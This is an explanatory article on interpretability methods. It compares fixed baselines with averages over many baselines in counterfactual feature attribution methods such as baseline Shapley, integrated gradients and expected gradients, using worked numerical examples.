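# Choosing the baseline in counterfactual attribution: one fixed comparison or an average over many

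## What does an attribution compare a model's output with?

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output for one input, called the explained input, by dividing that output among the input's features. The features may be the pixels of an image, the words of a question or the entries on a loan application. Each feature gets a score, and the full set of scores is called the attribution. A score is positive if the feature raised the output, negative if the feature lowered it, and near zero if the feature made little difference.

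People use attributions to check models that are too complicated to read line by line. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, tried their method on several neural networks. In one that graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, the scores concentrated on a few pixels that appeared to be lesions, which a specialist can check by eye. In another that sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, the scores exposed a spurious rule that treated the word "charles" as evidence for a yes-or-no question. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design. Other work, such as *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), scores units inside the network instead of input features.

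A score of this kind implies a comparison. To say that an applicant was refused a loan because of a short credit history is to say that the decision would have gone better without the short history. Here "without" has to mean "with a history of some other length", since every credit history has a length, and the size of the effect depends on which length is chosen. Sundararajan and colleagues built a comparison into their definition of attribution because people who blame a cause implicitly compare the outcome with what would happen in its absence. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace the same reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares two cases that are alike except for one circumstance. They identified 26 explanation methods, including the widely used SHAP and LIME, that score features by simulating their removal.

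### Missing features

The removal has to be simulated because most models need a value for every input. A model that predicts the course of a disease from ten measurements is a function of ten numbers and can't be evaluated on nine. Similarly, a convolutional network, for many years the standard design for image recognition, slides filters across a contiguous grid of pixels. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that this grid cannot have a hole in it. Researchers use the word missingness for what it means for a feature to be absent from a model that always needs a value for it. A vision transformer is an exception because it processes an image as a set of patches, and Jain and colleagues removed parts of images by leaving the patches out.

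Most models, though, need to be extended before a feature can be absent from their input. Covert and colleagues require the extension to give an output for any subset of the features, to ignore the values of features outside that subset, and to agree with the original model when all the features are present. Many functions meet these conditions, and the model does not determine which one to use. One option is to train a separate model for every subset, but ten features already have 1,024 subsets, and each newly trained model is a different function from the one being explained. The more common option, which takes less computation, is to keep the original model and fill in substitute values for the missing features.

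A baseline is a complete input that supplies the values a model receives for features treated as "absent". For an image, it might be an all-black picture, and for a table of measurements, the average of each column.

This solves the practical problem but leaves an ambiguity. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that a baseline must itself be a possible input, so nothing distinguishes a placeholder from a real value that happens to be the same. A black pixel that stands for "no information" has the same value as a black pixel in a photograph of a black cat, so the model responds to both in the same way, and that response can be strong. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out areas unrelated to the tumor in a brain scan that a classifier had correctly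 labeled "tumor". The label changed to "healthy", although the tumor was still visible. A method that scored the blacked-out areas by this change would treat them as contributing to the diagnosis.

### The Shapley value

Even with a baseline in hand, removing features one at a time gives poor scores when features work together. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate the subject with a model small enough to work through by hand. It has two features and multiplies them:

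f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂

The input being explained is (1, 1), so the output is 1, and the baseline is (0, 0). Replacing either feature alone with its baseline value lowers the output to 0. If each feature's score were the drop caused by replacing it, each would score 1, and the scores would add up to twice the output. Scoring each feature by the increase from adding it alone to the baseline gives too little credit instead, because the output stays at 0 and both features score 0.

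Game theory has a standard remedy. In a 1953 paper the mathematician Lloyd Shapley considered players who earn something together and asked how to divide it among them. Let v(S) be the amount that a group S of players can earn without the rest. The marginal contribution of player i to the group is the increase when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value of player i is a weighted average of these increases over every group S that does not already contain i:

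φᵢ = Σ w(S) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

Here n is the number of players and |S| is the number of members in S. If the players arrive one by one in a random order, the weight w(S) is the probability that the players who arrive before i are exactly the members of S. The Shapley value is therefore a player's average marginal contribution over all orders of arrival.

To carry this over to models, let the features be the players. A player can be in or out of a group without any philosophical trouble, whereas a feature cannot, so the formula needs a rule for v(S). Baseline Shapley is the version that takes its rule from a single baseline x′:

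v(S) = f(features in S from the explained input x, all others from x′)

Every feature starts at its baseline value and "arrives" when it switches to its value in the explained input. For the multiplying model, the output is f(0, 0) = 0 with no features switched, f(1, 0) = 0 with only feature 1 switched, f(0, 1) = 0 with only feature 2 switched, and f(1, 1) = 1 with both switched. If feature 1 arrives before feature 2, it adds 0 and feature 2 adds 1. In the other order, feature 2 adds 0 and feature 1 adds 1. Each feature therefore adds 0.5 on average over the two orders.

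### Integrated gradients

A different family of methods starts from the gradient, which gives, for each feature, the rate at which the model's output changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount. In a linear model this rate is the feature's coefficient, which practitioners have long read as a measure of importance. For a neural network, the gradient at the input being explained seems the natural substitute, and software can compute it for all features at once.

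The gradient at the explained input can miss an important feature because of saturation, where the output depends heavily on the feature but is flat near that input. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a method that used only this gradient would assign the feature zero attribution, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

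The same thing happens in large networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, an earlier paper by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), examined an image classifier that labelled a photograph "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those regions, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the classifier did not need those pixels. They then took thirty random images and gradually brightened each one from black to its normal intensity. The score levelled off before full brightness for every image, and at about a fifth of full brightness for most of them. A gradient taken at full brightness describes only the flat part of that curve.

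Integrated gradients, the method of the 2017 paper, collects gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the explained input. Draw a straight line between the two and let α run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the explained input. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average gradient for feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the distance from the feature's baseline value to its input value. In the saturated example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, the full change in output. For the multiplying model with baseline (0, 0), the line runs through the points (α, α). The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α on this line and averages one half as α goes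 from 0 to 1. The distance is 1, so feature 1 scores one half. Feature 2 gets the same score, so integrated gradients agrees with baseline Shapley on this model. The two methods can differ on other models, because integrated gradients moves all the features together, while baseline Shapley switches them one at a time.

Integration may not cure saturation as fully as the small example suggests. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) divided the line at the point where the output had completed 90 percent of its rise, and computed the scores from each stretch separately for 2,500 images. Overall, the scores from the second, nearly flat stretch were about 2.5 times as large as those from the first in one network, and roughly 1.7 and 1.8 times as large in two others. Gradients on the flat stretch are smaller but do not vanish, and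 the stretch is long, averaging 72 percent of the line in the first of these networks. Positive and negative contributions largely cancel in the total, but the scores of single pixels can remain substantial and noisy. The scores therefore have the right sum, but a given pixel's score may still come mostly from the part of the line where the output hardly changed.

### Four properties, and what they leave open

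An attribution is hard to test directly because nobody has the true scores to compare it with. Much of the literature therefore relies on axioms, properties that any reasonable method should have, and four of these recur.

Completeness, which game theorists call efficiency, means that the scores add up to the output at the explained input minus the output at the baseline. The scores therefore have the same unit as the output, so if a model estimates an insurance premium in dollars, each score is also in dollars. The dummy property means that a feature the model never uses gets a score of zero. Linearity applies to models built from other models. If a model's output is the average of two other models' outputs, its scores are the averages of their scores. Symmetry means that two features with interchangeable roles in the model get equal scores, provided that they have equal values in the explained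 input and equal values in the baseline.

Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients both have all four properties. Baseline Shapley satisfies completeness because, whatever order the features arrive in, the steps lead from the output at the baseline to the output at the explained input, so the changes sum to the difference between the two. Averaging over orders preserves this sum. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the matching argument for integrated gradients. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the gradient along the line from the baseline to the input gives the total change in output. The dummy property holds because the gradient with respect to an unused feature is zero everywhere on the line, and linearity holds because the derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the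 derivatives.

Shapley also proved the stronger result that, once v is given, his formula is the only one with these four properties. Advocates of Shapley-based explanations often cite this theorem. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that it does not specify how to obtain v from a model, and that different ways of doing so lead to very different scores for the same prediction. The objection is correct, and it applies to the baseline, which enters the calculation through v. Uniqueness results for integrated gradients do not settle which baseline to use either. The original 2017 claim has counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have since proved four replacements from other sets of axioms, but in all of them the user supplies the baseline.

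### One model, one input, three baselines

The multiplying model shows how much the scores depend on the baseline supplied. If the baseline changes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) while the function and the explained input (1, 1) stay the same, feature 1 has the same value in the baseline as in the explained input. Baseline Shapley then gives feature 1 a score of 0, because switching it changes nothing in either order, and feature 2 a score of 1, because switching it always raises the output from f(1, 0) = 0 to f(1, 1) = 1. Integrated gradients gives the same scores. Feature 1 doesn't change between the baseline and the input, so its score is 0. Feature 2 changes by 1, and its gradient, which equals x₁, is 1 all along the line, so its score is 1.

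If the baseline is (1, 1), the input is compared with itself, so there is no difference to divide between the features and both score 0.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Difference to divide | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores in every row are correct for their baseline, and every row satisfies all four axioms. The middle row satisfies symmetry even though the two features have interchangeable roles in the model and receive different scores, because symmetry applies only when the features also have equal values in the baseline, and here they do not. The dummy property gives a score of 0 to any feature the model ignores, but a score of 0 does not prove that the model ignores a feature. The model uses feature 1, which scores 0 in the middle row.

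Sometimes the needs of the person asking for an explanation are a good reason to prefer one row. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an applicant whom a model has refused a loan. Because an explanation based on age is of little use to the applicant, they suggest a baseline with the same age as the applicant and different values for things the applicant could change, such as a high school diploma. Age then scores 0 by construction, just as feature 1 does with the baseline (1, 0), and the scores cover only what the applicant can act on.

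Often there is no such purpose, and then no single baseline is better justified than the others. For those cases, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest drawing many baselines from a probability distribution and averaging the resulting scores. Anyone using these methods therefore has to choose between one fixed baseline and an average over many.

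## Can a single fixed baseline be neutral?

People who explain a model with one fixed baseline usually want it to be neutral, meaning that it adds no information of its own and the scores reflect only the input being explained. Most look for an input that seems empty, such as a black picture or a row of averages. More recently, some have first chosen an output that counts as uninformative and then looked for inputs that produce it.

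### Zero baselines and blindness

Many implementations use an input of all zeros by default. This assumes that zero means "nothing here", which is plausible for a pixel but often false for other inputs. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, imagine a model trained on health records that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. For this model, a blood sugar of zero indicates a dying patient rather than a missing measurement. An ordinary reading would then get a large score for lowering the risk, only because it is compared with a fatal one.

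Categories cause a similar problem. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, mention a column that codes four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, where zero is just one of the four. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) likewise say that all-zero baselines are often meaningless in medicine. Data preparation can also change what zero means. If each column is rescaled to have an average of zero, as Haug and colleagues did with their continuous columns, a baseline of zeros is the average input. Two studies that report a "zero baseline" may therefore have used quite different comparisons.

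Even where zero is a sensible stand-in for absence, a zero baseline hides the effect of any feature whose actual value is zero. Integrated gradients includes the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in each feature's score, so a feature at its baseline value scores zero however strongly the model responds to it. Sturmfels and colleagues extend their thought experiment to a patient whose blood sugar really is zero. The model predicts a high risk for that reason, but with an all-zero baseline, blood sugar gets a score of 0.

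The same thing happens with black pixels. An explanation of an image classifier's "killer whale" prediction that used a black baseline did not highlight the black parts of the whale. With a baseline of another colour, pixels of that colour would get no score instead. Pixels close to the baseline colour also have their scores scaled down, because the average gradient is multiplied by the difference from the baseline. With a black baseline and equal average gradients, a pixel of brightness 5 gets one fiftieth of the score of a pixel of brightness 250. Baseline Shapley also gives a feature a score of zero when its value equals the baseline value, as the multiplying model showed with the baseline (1, 0).

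Part of this behaviour is intended. A missing feature should score zero, and the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP made this an axiom. But a feature that is present can have the same value as the baseline, as in the photograph of the black cat, and then it scores zero too.

### Other single baselines

Using the dataset average as the baseline replaces an absent feature with a typical value. This avoids extreme values such as a blood sugar of zero, but values that are typical separately may not form a typical example together. The average of many photographs is close to a plain grey rectangle, which resembles none of them, and the average loan applicant may have a value of 0.4 in a yes-or-no field for holding a diploma. The blind spot also moves to the average, so an applicant with an average income gets a score of 0 for income even if the model relies on income heavily.

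A blurred copy of the explained image removes fine detail but keeps the broad areas of colour, which fits the everyday idea of a picture that has lost its information. However, a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes under blurring, so its factor is close to zero. Sturmfels and colleagues therefore expect this baseline to favour edges and texture over smooth regions. Someone also has to choose the strength of the blur. A very weak blur leaves the baseline almost identical to the input, so there is hardly any difference to explain, while a very strong one approaches a constant colour and brings back the problem with constant-colour baselines. In a table, it is also unclear what to blur, since neighbouring columns may be unrelated. Haug and colleagues therefore shuffled the columns 1,000 times and averaged the results.

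The farthest valid input, or maximum-distance baseline, avoids blindness by setting each pixel to whichever end of the permitted range is farther from its actual value. Every pixel then differs from its baseline by at least about half the range. But the baseline is a crude negative of the photograph, bright where the original is dark, and the object's outline may still be plainly visible. Sturmfels and colleagues object that this baseline contains a lot of information about the original and so doesn't represent missing information. The baseline also jumps abruptly in the middle of the range. On a scale from 0 to 255, a pixel of brightness 127 is compared with 255 and a pixel of brightness 128 with 0. If their average gradients are equal, these two almost identical greys get scores of opposite sign.

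The remaining option is to draw one baseline at random. A uniform draw picks each pixel independently, with every permitted value equally likely, which produces static. Some of the random pixels will be close to the corresponding input pixels, so the blind spot breaks up into specks scattered over the image, in different places on each run. A Gaussian draw adds random noise to the input being explained. If the noise is weak, the baseline is nearly the same as the input, and the scores account for only a very small difference. If the noise is strong and the values stay within the permitted range, the result approaches a uniform draw.

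*Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* argues against constant, averaged and blurred baselines because each brings in an assumption about colour, texture or frequency that does not match the model's behaviour. The resulting maps can be biased, fragile and open to manipulation. The paper proposes computing a baseline by perturbing the input being explained, which removes the fixed rule about colour or blur but gives each input its own baseline.

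Haug and colleagues classify baseline methods in two ways. A method is static if it gives the same baseline for every explained input, and dynamic otherwise. It is deterministic if rerunning it on the same input always gives the same baseline, and stochastic otherwise.

| Baseline | Across inputs | Across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, such as zero | static | deterministic |
| Farthest valid input | dynamic | deterministic |
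| Blurred input | dynamic | stochastic |
| Gaussian draw | dynamic | stochastic |
| Uniform draw | dynamic | stochastic |
| Average of a random sample of training data | static | stochastic |

Some of these labels depend on the implementation. Blurring a photograph in the ordinary way gives the same picture each time, so it is deterministic by the definition above. The label "stochastic" fits the version with shuffled columns better. If a researcher makes one uniform draw, saves it and reuses it for every input, that baseline is both static and deterministic.

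The distinction between static and dynamic baselines matters when someone compares explanations. If two loan applicants have the same baseline, then by completeness the difference between their total scores equals the difference between their outputs. If their baselines differ, part of the difference in totals may come from the baselines, and the applicant with the larger total may not have the larger output.

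### How far the scores move

Several studies find that the choice of baseline matters in practice. Haug and colleagues tried six kinds of baseline with four attribution methods on five tabular datasets. All four methods were very sensitive to the baseline, and no baseline was best in every case. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) uses COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and their risk of reoffending, to study why methods give different scores for the same prediction. It attributes the disagreement mainly to how the methods measure effects, rather than to some explanations being better than others. The size of a score depends strongly on the baseline, even in methods where the user never chooses one. For example, multiplying the gradient by the input is a one-step approximation to integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

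Sarpong and Commey write that, for the same model and input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline and with a mean baseline can give most features opposite signs. A feature that appears to raise the output under one baseline would then appear to lower it under the other. They credit this finding to Sturmfels and colleagues, whose article reports no such comparison. Its maps show the absolute values of the scores, which removes the signs, and the dataset mean is not among the baselines it compares.

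A linear model shows that such a disagreement is possible. Each feature's score is its coefficient times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). If the model favours higher incomes and the average income is $50,000, an applicant's income of $30,000 raises the output compared with an income of zero but lowers it compared with the average. For features that are never negative, the sign flips whenever the model uses the feature and its value lies between zero and the average. Most people are below the average for incomes, counts and other skewed quantities, so one person could easily have flipped signs on most features. How often this happens in trained neural networks would have to be measured, and the citation doesn't provide a measurement.

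### Defining neutrality by the output

If no input is neutral under every model, perhaps neutrality can be defined by the model's output instead. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) does this for image classifiers. It specifies a reference prediction instead of a baseline image. This prediction has maximum entropy, meaning that every class has the same probability, which is 0.1 percent if there are 1,000 classes. The algorithm starts at the image being explained and alters it step by step to move the network's prediction towards the uniform one, collecting gradients along the way.

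The user no longer has to choose a colour to represent absence. But the procedure must stop at some image, and the scores add up to the difference between the outputs at the explained image and at that stopping point. The algorithm has therefore in effect chosen the stopping point as the baseline. The prediction there may not be uniform. Martino and Tschiatschek limit the length of each step to make the sum of gradients more accurate, but find that this leaves the final prediction farther from the intended one. The stopping point also depends on how strongly they smooth the image.

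They compared the method with ten others on six networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The method had the best average on five of the six networks in a test of whether the sizes of the scores match the changes in the network's confidence as pixels are added. A method that starts from a blurred image did better on tests that use only the ranking of the pixels. These results are weak evidence about the uniform reference by itself, because the method also changes the path and adds smoothing. Versions with the same reference and no smoothing did worse.

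A uniform prediction is also only one candidate for a neutral output. In *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, Hentschel (2026) starts from the view that an explanation should answer why the model predicts this value rather than a neutral one. The neutral value is the best prediction someone could make without knowing anything about the particular case. This is the average outcome for a number, such as a house price, and the overall frequency of each class for a classification.

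These two definitions can give very different neutral predictions. Suppose a model predicts whether patients have a disease that affects one person in a hundred. The uniform prediction is 50 percent, and Hentschel's neutral prediction is 1 percent. If a patient's predicted risk is 5 percent, the scores have a negative sum under the first definition and a positive sum under the second. The disease's frequency seems the better choice for this patient, since a 50 percent chance of having a rare disease would be alarming. Izzo and colleagues (2021) propose putting the baseline on the decision boundary, where the model switches from one decision to the other. This suits someone who wants to know why a decision went one way, but the boundary may be far from a typical prediction.

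The principle of using the model's typical prediction still leaves a choice of how to compute it. In a companion paper from the same month, *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (2026), Hentschel averages a classifier's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. *Canonical Integrated Gradients* instead converts the class frequencies to logits. The results differ because the conversion is not linear. If a well-calibrated model gives half of its cases a probability of 50 percent and the other half 1 percent, the class frequency is 25.5 percent, but averaging the logits and converting back gives about 9 percent.

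### Many inputs are neutral

Suppose everyone agrees on the neutral output. It is tempting to assume that the average input produces it, and for a linear model it does. Hentschel shows how this fails with a small nonlinear model:

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂

Suppose a model predicts (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where the two features are independent and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average of (x₁ − 1)² is the variance plus the squared distance of the average from 1, or 1 + 1 = 2. Since x₂ averages 0, the average prediction is also 2. But at the average input (0, 0), the model predicts (0 − 1)² + 0 = 1. A baseline of averages therefore explains how far a prediction is from 1, not how far it is from the average prediction of 2. In a simulation with a million inputs, the scores from this baseline added up to about 1 on average, whereas scores measured from the average prediction would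 add up to about 0.

For a single input the error can reverse the explanation. Take the input (0, 0.5), where the model predicts 1.5. This is higher than the prediction at the average input and lower than the average prediction. Because the model adds a term in x₁ to a term in x₂, integrated gradients gives each feature the change in its own term, and the scores are easy to work out for any baseline:

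| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the average input | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| (−0.5, −0.25) | 2 | −1.25 | 0.75 | −0.5 |

The last three baselines all produce the neutral output of 2, so their scores have the same sum. But each feature has a positive score with one of these baselines and a negative score with another. The inputs that produce the neutral output form a curve in the plane, and every point on it is equally neutral if only the output matters.

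A single baseline can have a neutral output, but neutrality does not determine which neutral input to use. Averaging the neutral inputs into one doesn't solve this, because they lie on a curve and their average can fall off it. For example, the midpoint of (0, 1) and (1, 2) is (0.5, 1.5), where the model predicts 1.75 instead of the neutral value. Hentschel instead averages the scores over many observed inputs whose predictions are close to neutral, which gives up the single baseline.

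### What a single baseline is good for

A baseline can be useful without being neutral. With a single baseline, it is easy to state what the scores explain: why the model's output for this input differs from its output for the baseline. Anyone can look at the baseline, run the model on it and check that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs. If the baseline is a poor comparison, such as a blood sugar of zero, a doctor who sees it can say so.

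In Sundararajan and Najmi's loan example, the user wants age to score 0, so the baseline has the applicant's own age. The model may still depend on age, though, and the other scores can reflect this. If a diploma helps younger applicants more than older ones, the diploma's score is the effect at this applicant's age. An auditor who suspects age discrimination would need a different baseline, because this one guarantees a score of 0 for age. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that the flexibility has a drawback, since the user has to choose a baseline and keep its influence in mind when reading the scores.

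A saved baseline also makes the result reproducible. Another person with the same model can calculate the same scores, apart from approximation error, without the training data or the same random draws. Hentschel generally prefers an average over many baselines but makes an exception for audits, regulatory records and side-by-side comparisons, where someone may have to produce one reference that others can inspect. For these cases, Hentschel suggests using the neutral input closest to the average input. In the model above, that is roughly (−0.37, 0.13), and the scores for the input (0, 0.5) are about −0.87 and 0.37.

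Choosing the closest neutral point as the baseline gives the intended total and a rule that others can repeat. That point may still be an unrealistic input, because it may lie in a gap between the observed cases. Which neutral point is closest also depends on the units, so measuring one feature in grams instead of kilograms can change the choice unless the features are first put on a common scale.

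### Is dependence on the baseline a fault?

Sarpong and Commey argue that attribution scores should depend on the baseline, because changing the baseline changes the question. They consider this dependence a failure only if researchers don't say which baseline they used, or if they present the attribution as the one correct answer even though it depends on a setting they chose.

To make the choice visible, they propose a checklist of ten things to report:

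1. The model, its training and the exact output to explain, for example a probability or a logit.
2. What counts as a feature, and how the scores were processed for display.
3. The baseline, or the reference distribution and the number of samples from it.
4. How absent features get their values.
5. The path from baseline to input, or the way of sampling groups of features.
6. Which axioms the method satisfies.
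7. The amount of computation, the random seeds and the approximation error.
8. Whether the scores change when the model's weights or its training labels are randomized.
9. At least one measure of how well the scores reflect the model, and one of how stable they are.
10. The known failures that could affect this use.

For a single baseline, the third item can be very short. One of the two sample reports, for integrated gradients on an image classifier, describes the baseline as a copy of the input blurred with a width of 30 pixels, which is enough for someone else to reconstruct it. The second item matters for the dispute about signs because a map of absolute values can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

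The argument is right that a reader who knows the baseline can tell which question the scores answer, but it gives less help to someone who has yet to choose a baseline. Elsewhere in the survey, Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and recommend a blurred or average image instead. A researcher who reports a black baseline for the photograph of the killer whale has satisfied the third item of the checklist, but the black parts of the whale still score zero.

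## What does averaging over many baselines compute, and what can it hide?

A program that averages over baselines draws them from a probability distribution called the reference distribution. In practice this is often a dataset of training examples. Hentschel treats a fixed baseline as the extreme case, a distribution with all its probability on one input.

### Random-baseline Shapley and expected gradients

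Write φᵢ(x, x′) for the baseline Shapley score of feature i when x is the explained input and x′ is the baseline. Random-baseline Shapley, as Sundararajan and Najmi define it, is the average of this score over baselines from a distribution D:

RBᵢ(x) = E[φᵢ(x, x′)], with x′ drawn from D

The symbol E stands for an average weighted by probability. If D is a dataset of 1,000 equally likely examples, E is the sum of their scores divided by 1,000.

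Expected gradients does the same for integrated gradients. Since integrated gradients is itself an average along a line, this makes an average of averages, and Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, merge the two into one:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)], with x′ drawn from D and α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

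To estimate this, a program draws a baseline and a random position on the line from that baseline to the input being explained. It computes the gradient at that position, multiplies it by the difference between input and baseline, and repeats with new draws. Erion and colleagues wanted a fast estimate because they used attributions during training, where computing a full integral for every example at every step would have been far too slow. For example, they penalised an image network when neighbouring pixels got very different scores.

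For example, suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂, the explained input is (1, 1), and the reference distribution contains the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 1), each with probability one half. Each feature scores 0.5 against (0, 0) and 0 against (1, 1), so both methods give each feature an average of 0.25.

### Averaging the outputs or averaging the scores

Another way to use a distribution of baselines in the Shapley value is to average the model's outputs first. This method defines the value of a group S of features as the model's mean output when those features keep their values in x and the others take their values from each baseline in turn. It then applies the Shapley formula once. Merrick and Taly (2019) proved in *The Explanation Game* that this gives the same scores as computing Shapley values for each baseline separately and averaging them.

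The proof takes a few lines. Let v_r(S) be the model's output when the features in S come from x and the rest come from a baseline r, and let V(S) = E[v_r(S)] be the average of these outputs over the reference distribution. The Shapley value of feature i for V is

φᵢ(V) = Σ w(S) × [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

= Σ w(S) × E[v_r(S ∪ {i}) − v_r(S)]

= E[Σ w(S) × (v_r(S ∪ {i}) − v_r(S))]

= E[φᵢ(v_r)]

The second line substitutes the definition of V. The third moves the average outside the sum, which is valid because the weights w(S) depend only on the size of the group and not on the baseline. The expression inside the average is the ordinary baseline Shapley score for r. This is an application of the linearity axiom, since V is a weighted sum of the games v_r.

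In the small example, the average output is 0.5 with no features switched. Switching only feature 1 leaves it at 0.5, the mean of f(1, 0) = 0 and f(1, 1) = 1, and the same holds for feature 2. Switching both raises it to 1. The first feature switched therefore adds nothing and the second adds 0.5, so each scores 0.25 when averaged over the two orders, as before.

The theorem means that a score against a whole population is just the mean of scores that each compare two inputs. The theorem requires the reference distribution to be the same for every group S. Conditional Shapley doesn't meet this condition because it draws the absent features from their distribution given the present ones, and that distribution changes each time a feature is added to S.

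Computing the scores separately for each baseline makes it possible to store them and examine how they vary. Averaging the outputs first gives the same final numbers but doesn't produce the individual scores.

### What happens to the axioms

Averaging preserves the dummy property, since a feature that the model doesn't use scores zero against every baseline, so its average is also zero. It preserves linearity for a similar reason. Sundararajan and Najmi add a property they call demand monotonicity, which requires that if raising a feature can never lower the output, raising it in the explained input can't lower its score.

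Completeness survives in a changed form. Against each baseline the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so after averaging they add up to

f(x) − E[f(x′)]

which is the output at the explained input minus the mean output over the baselines. In the small example that is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Neither baseline has an output of 0.5, though. One gives 0 and the other gives 1, so the scores explain a difference from an output that no member of the distribution produces. Unlike with a fixed baseline, there is no single input to inspect.

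That drawback is sometimes acceptable. In *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, Lelièvre and Chen (2024) used brain scans to predict properties of the images people were viewing. An input of zeros would represent "no signal" poorly, because a resting brain rarely has zero activity. They took baselines from the dataset instead, so their scores add up to the prediction minus the mean prediction for those baselines.

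Symmetry, meaning that interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores, is guaranteed only if the baseline distribution also treats the two features alike. Sundararajan and Najmi include this condition, but Erion and colleagues omit it when they claim symmetry for expected gradients. In an example from Merrick and Taly, a moving company's model recommends an applicant only if the applicant is male and a good lifter, which is the multiplying model with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Among the applicants, 10 percent are neither, 40 percent are men who lift badly and 50 percent are men who lift well. For a male applicant who lifts well, the average score is 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting, even though the model uses the two features in exactly the same way. The scores differ because 90 percent of the applicants are men, so most baselines match him on that feature, which then gets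 no credit. The 0.05 could easily mislead an auditor looking for sex discrimination.

### The average baseline gives different scores

Averaging the baselines first and computing a single attribution from the result would take much less work, but it can give different scores from averaging the attributions. In the small example, the average of (0, 0) and (1, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), where the model's output is 0.25. The difference to divide is then 0.75, so each feature scores 0.375, compared with 0.25 when the attributions are averaged over the two baselines.

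| Baselines, all equally likely | Mean output at the baselines | Score of each feature |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| (0.5, 0.5) alone | 0.25 | 0.375 |

All three rows have the same average baseline. The second row agrees with the third because its two features vary independently. In the first row, the features always rise and fall together, so their product is larger on average than the product of their averages. Sundararajan and Najmi use the first two distributions to make the related point that replacing a distribution with an independent one that has the same values for each feature changes the sum of the scores.

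The two calculations also give different results when a single feature has a curved effect, even if the features are independent. One example is Hentschel's model (x₁ − 1)² + x₂. For the input (0, 0.5), using the average input as the baseline gave scores of 0 and 0.5, whereas expected gradients over the data distribution gives −1 and 0.5. Feature 1's score therefore changes from zero to the larger of the two in absolute value.

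For a linear model, averaging attributions over many baselines always gives the same result as using the mean of those baselines. Each feature's attribution is its coefficient times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so the average is the coefficient times the difference between xᵢ and the mean of x′ᵢ. Sundararajan and Najmi state this agreement for linear models with independent features, but independence matters only for conditional Shapley, which they cover in the same remark.

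Erion and colleagues motivate expected gradients by pointing out that a fixed black baseline gives black pixels a score of 0. But in a linear model, expected gradients also give an applicant with an exactly average income a mean score of 0 for income. The income raises the output against poorer baselines and lowers it against richer ones, and the two effects cancel.

### SmoothGrad

*SmoothGrad* (2017) describes a well-known technique for images that also averages over random draws. The technique adds random noise to the explained image many times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps to get a cleaner-looking one. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares this with expected gradients when the baselines are noisy copies of the explained image. In that case, the version of SmoothGrad that multiplies gradients by pixel values has nearly the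 same formula as expected gradients. SmoothGrad takes each gradient at the noisy copy and multiplies it by that copy, while expected gradients takes the gradient anywhere on the line between the image and the noisy copy and multiplies it by the difference between them.

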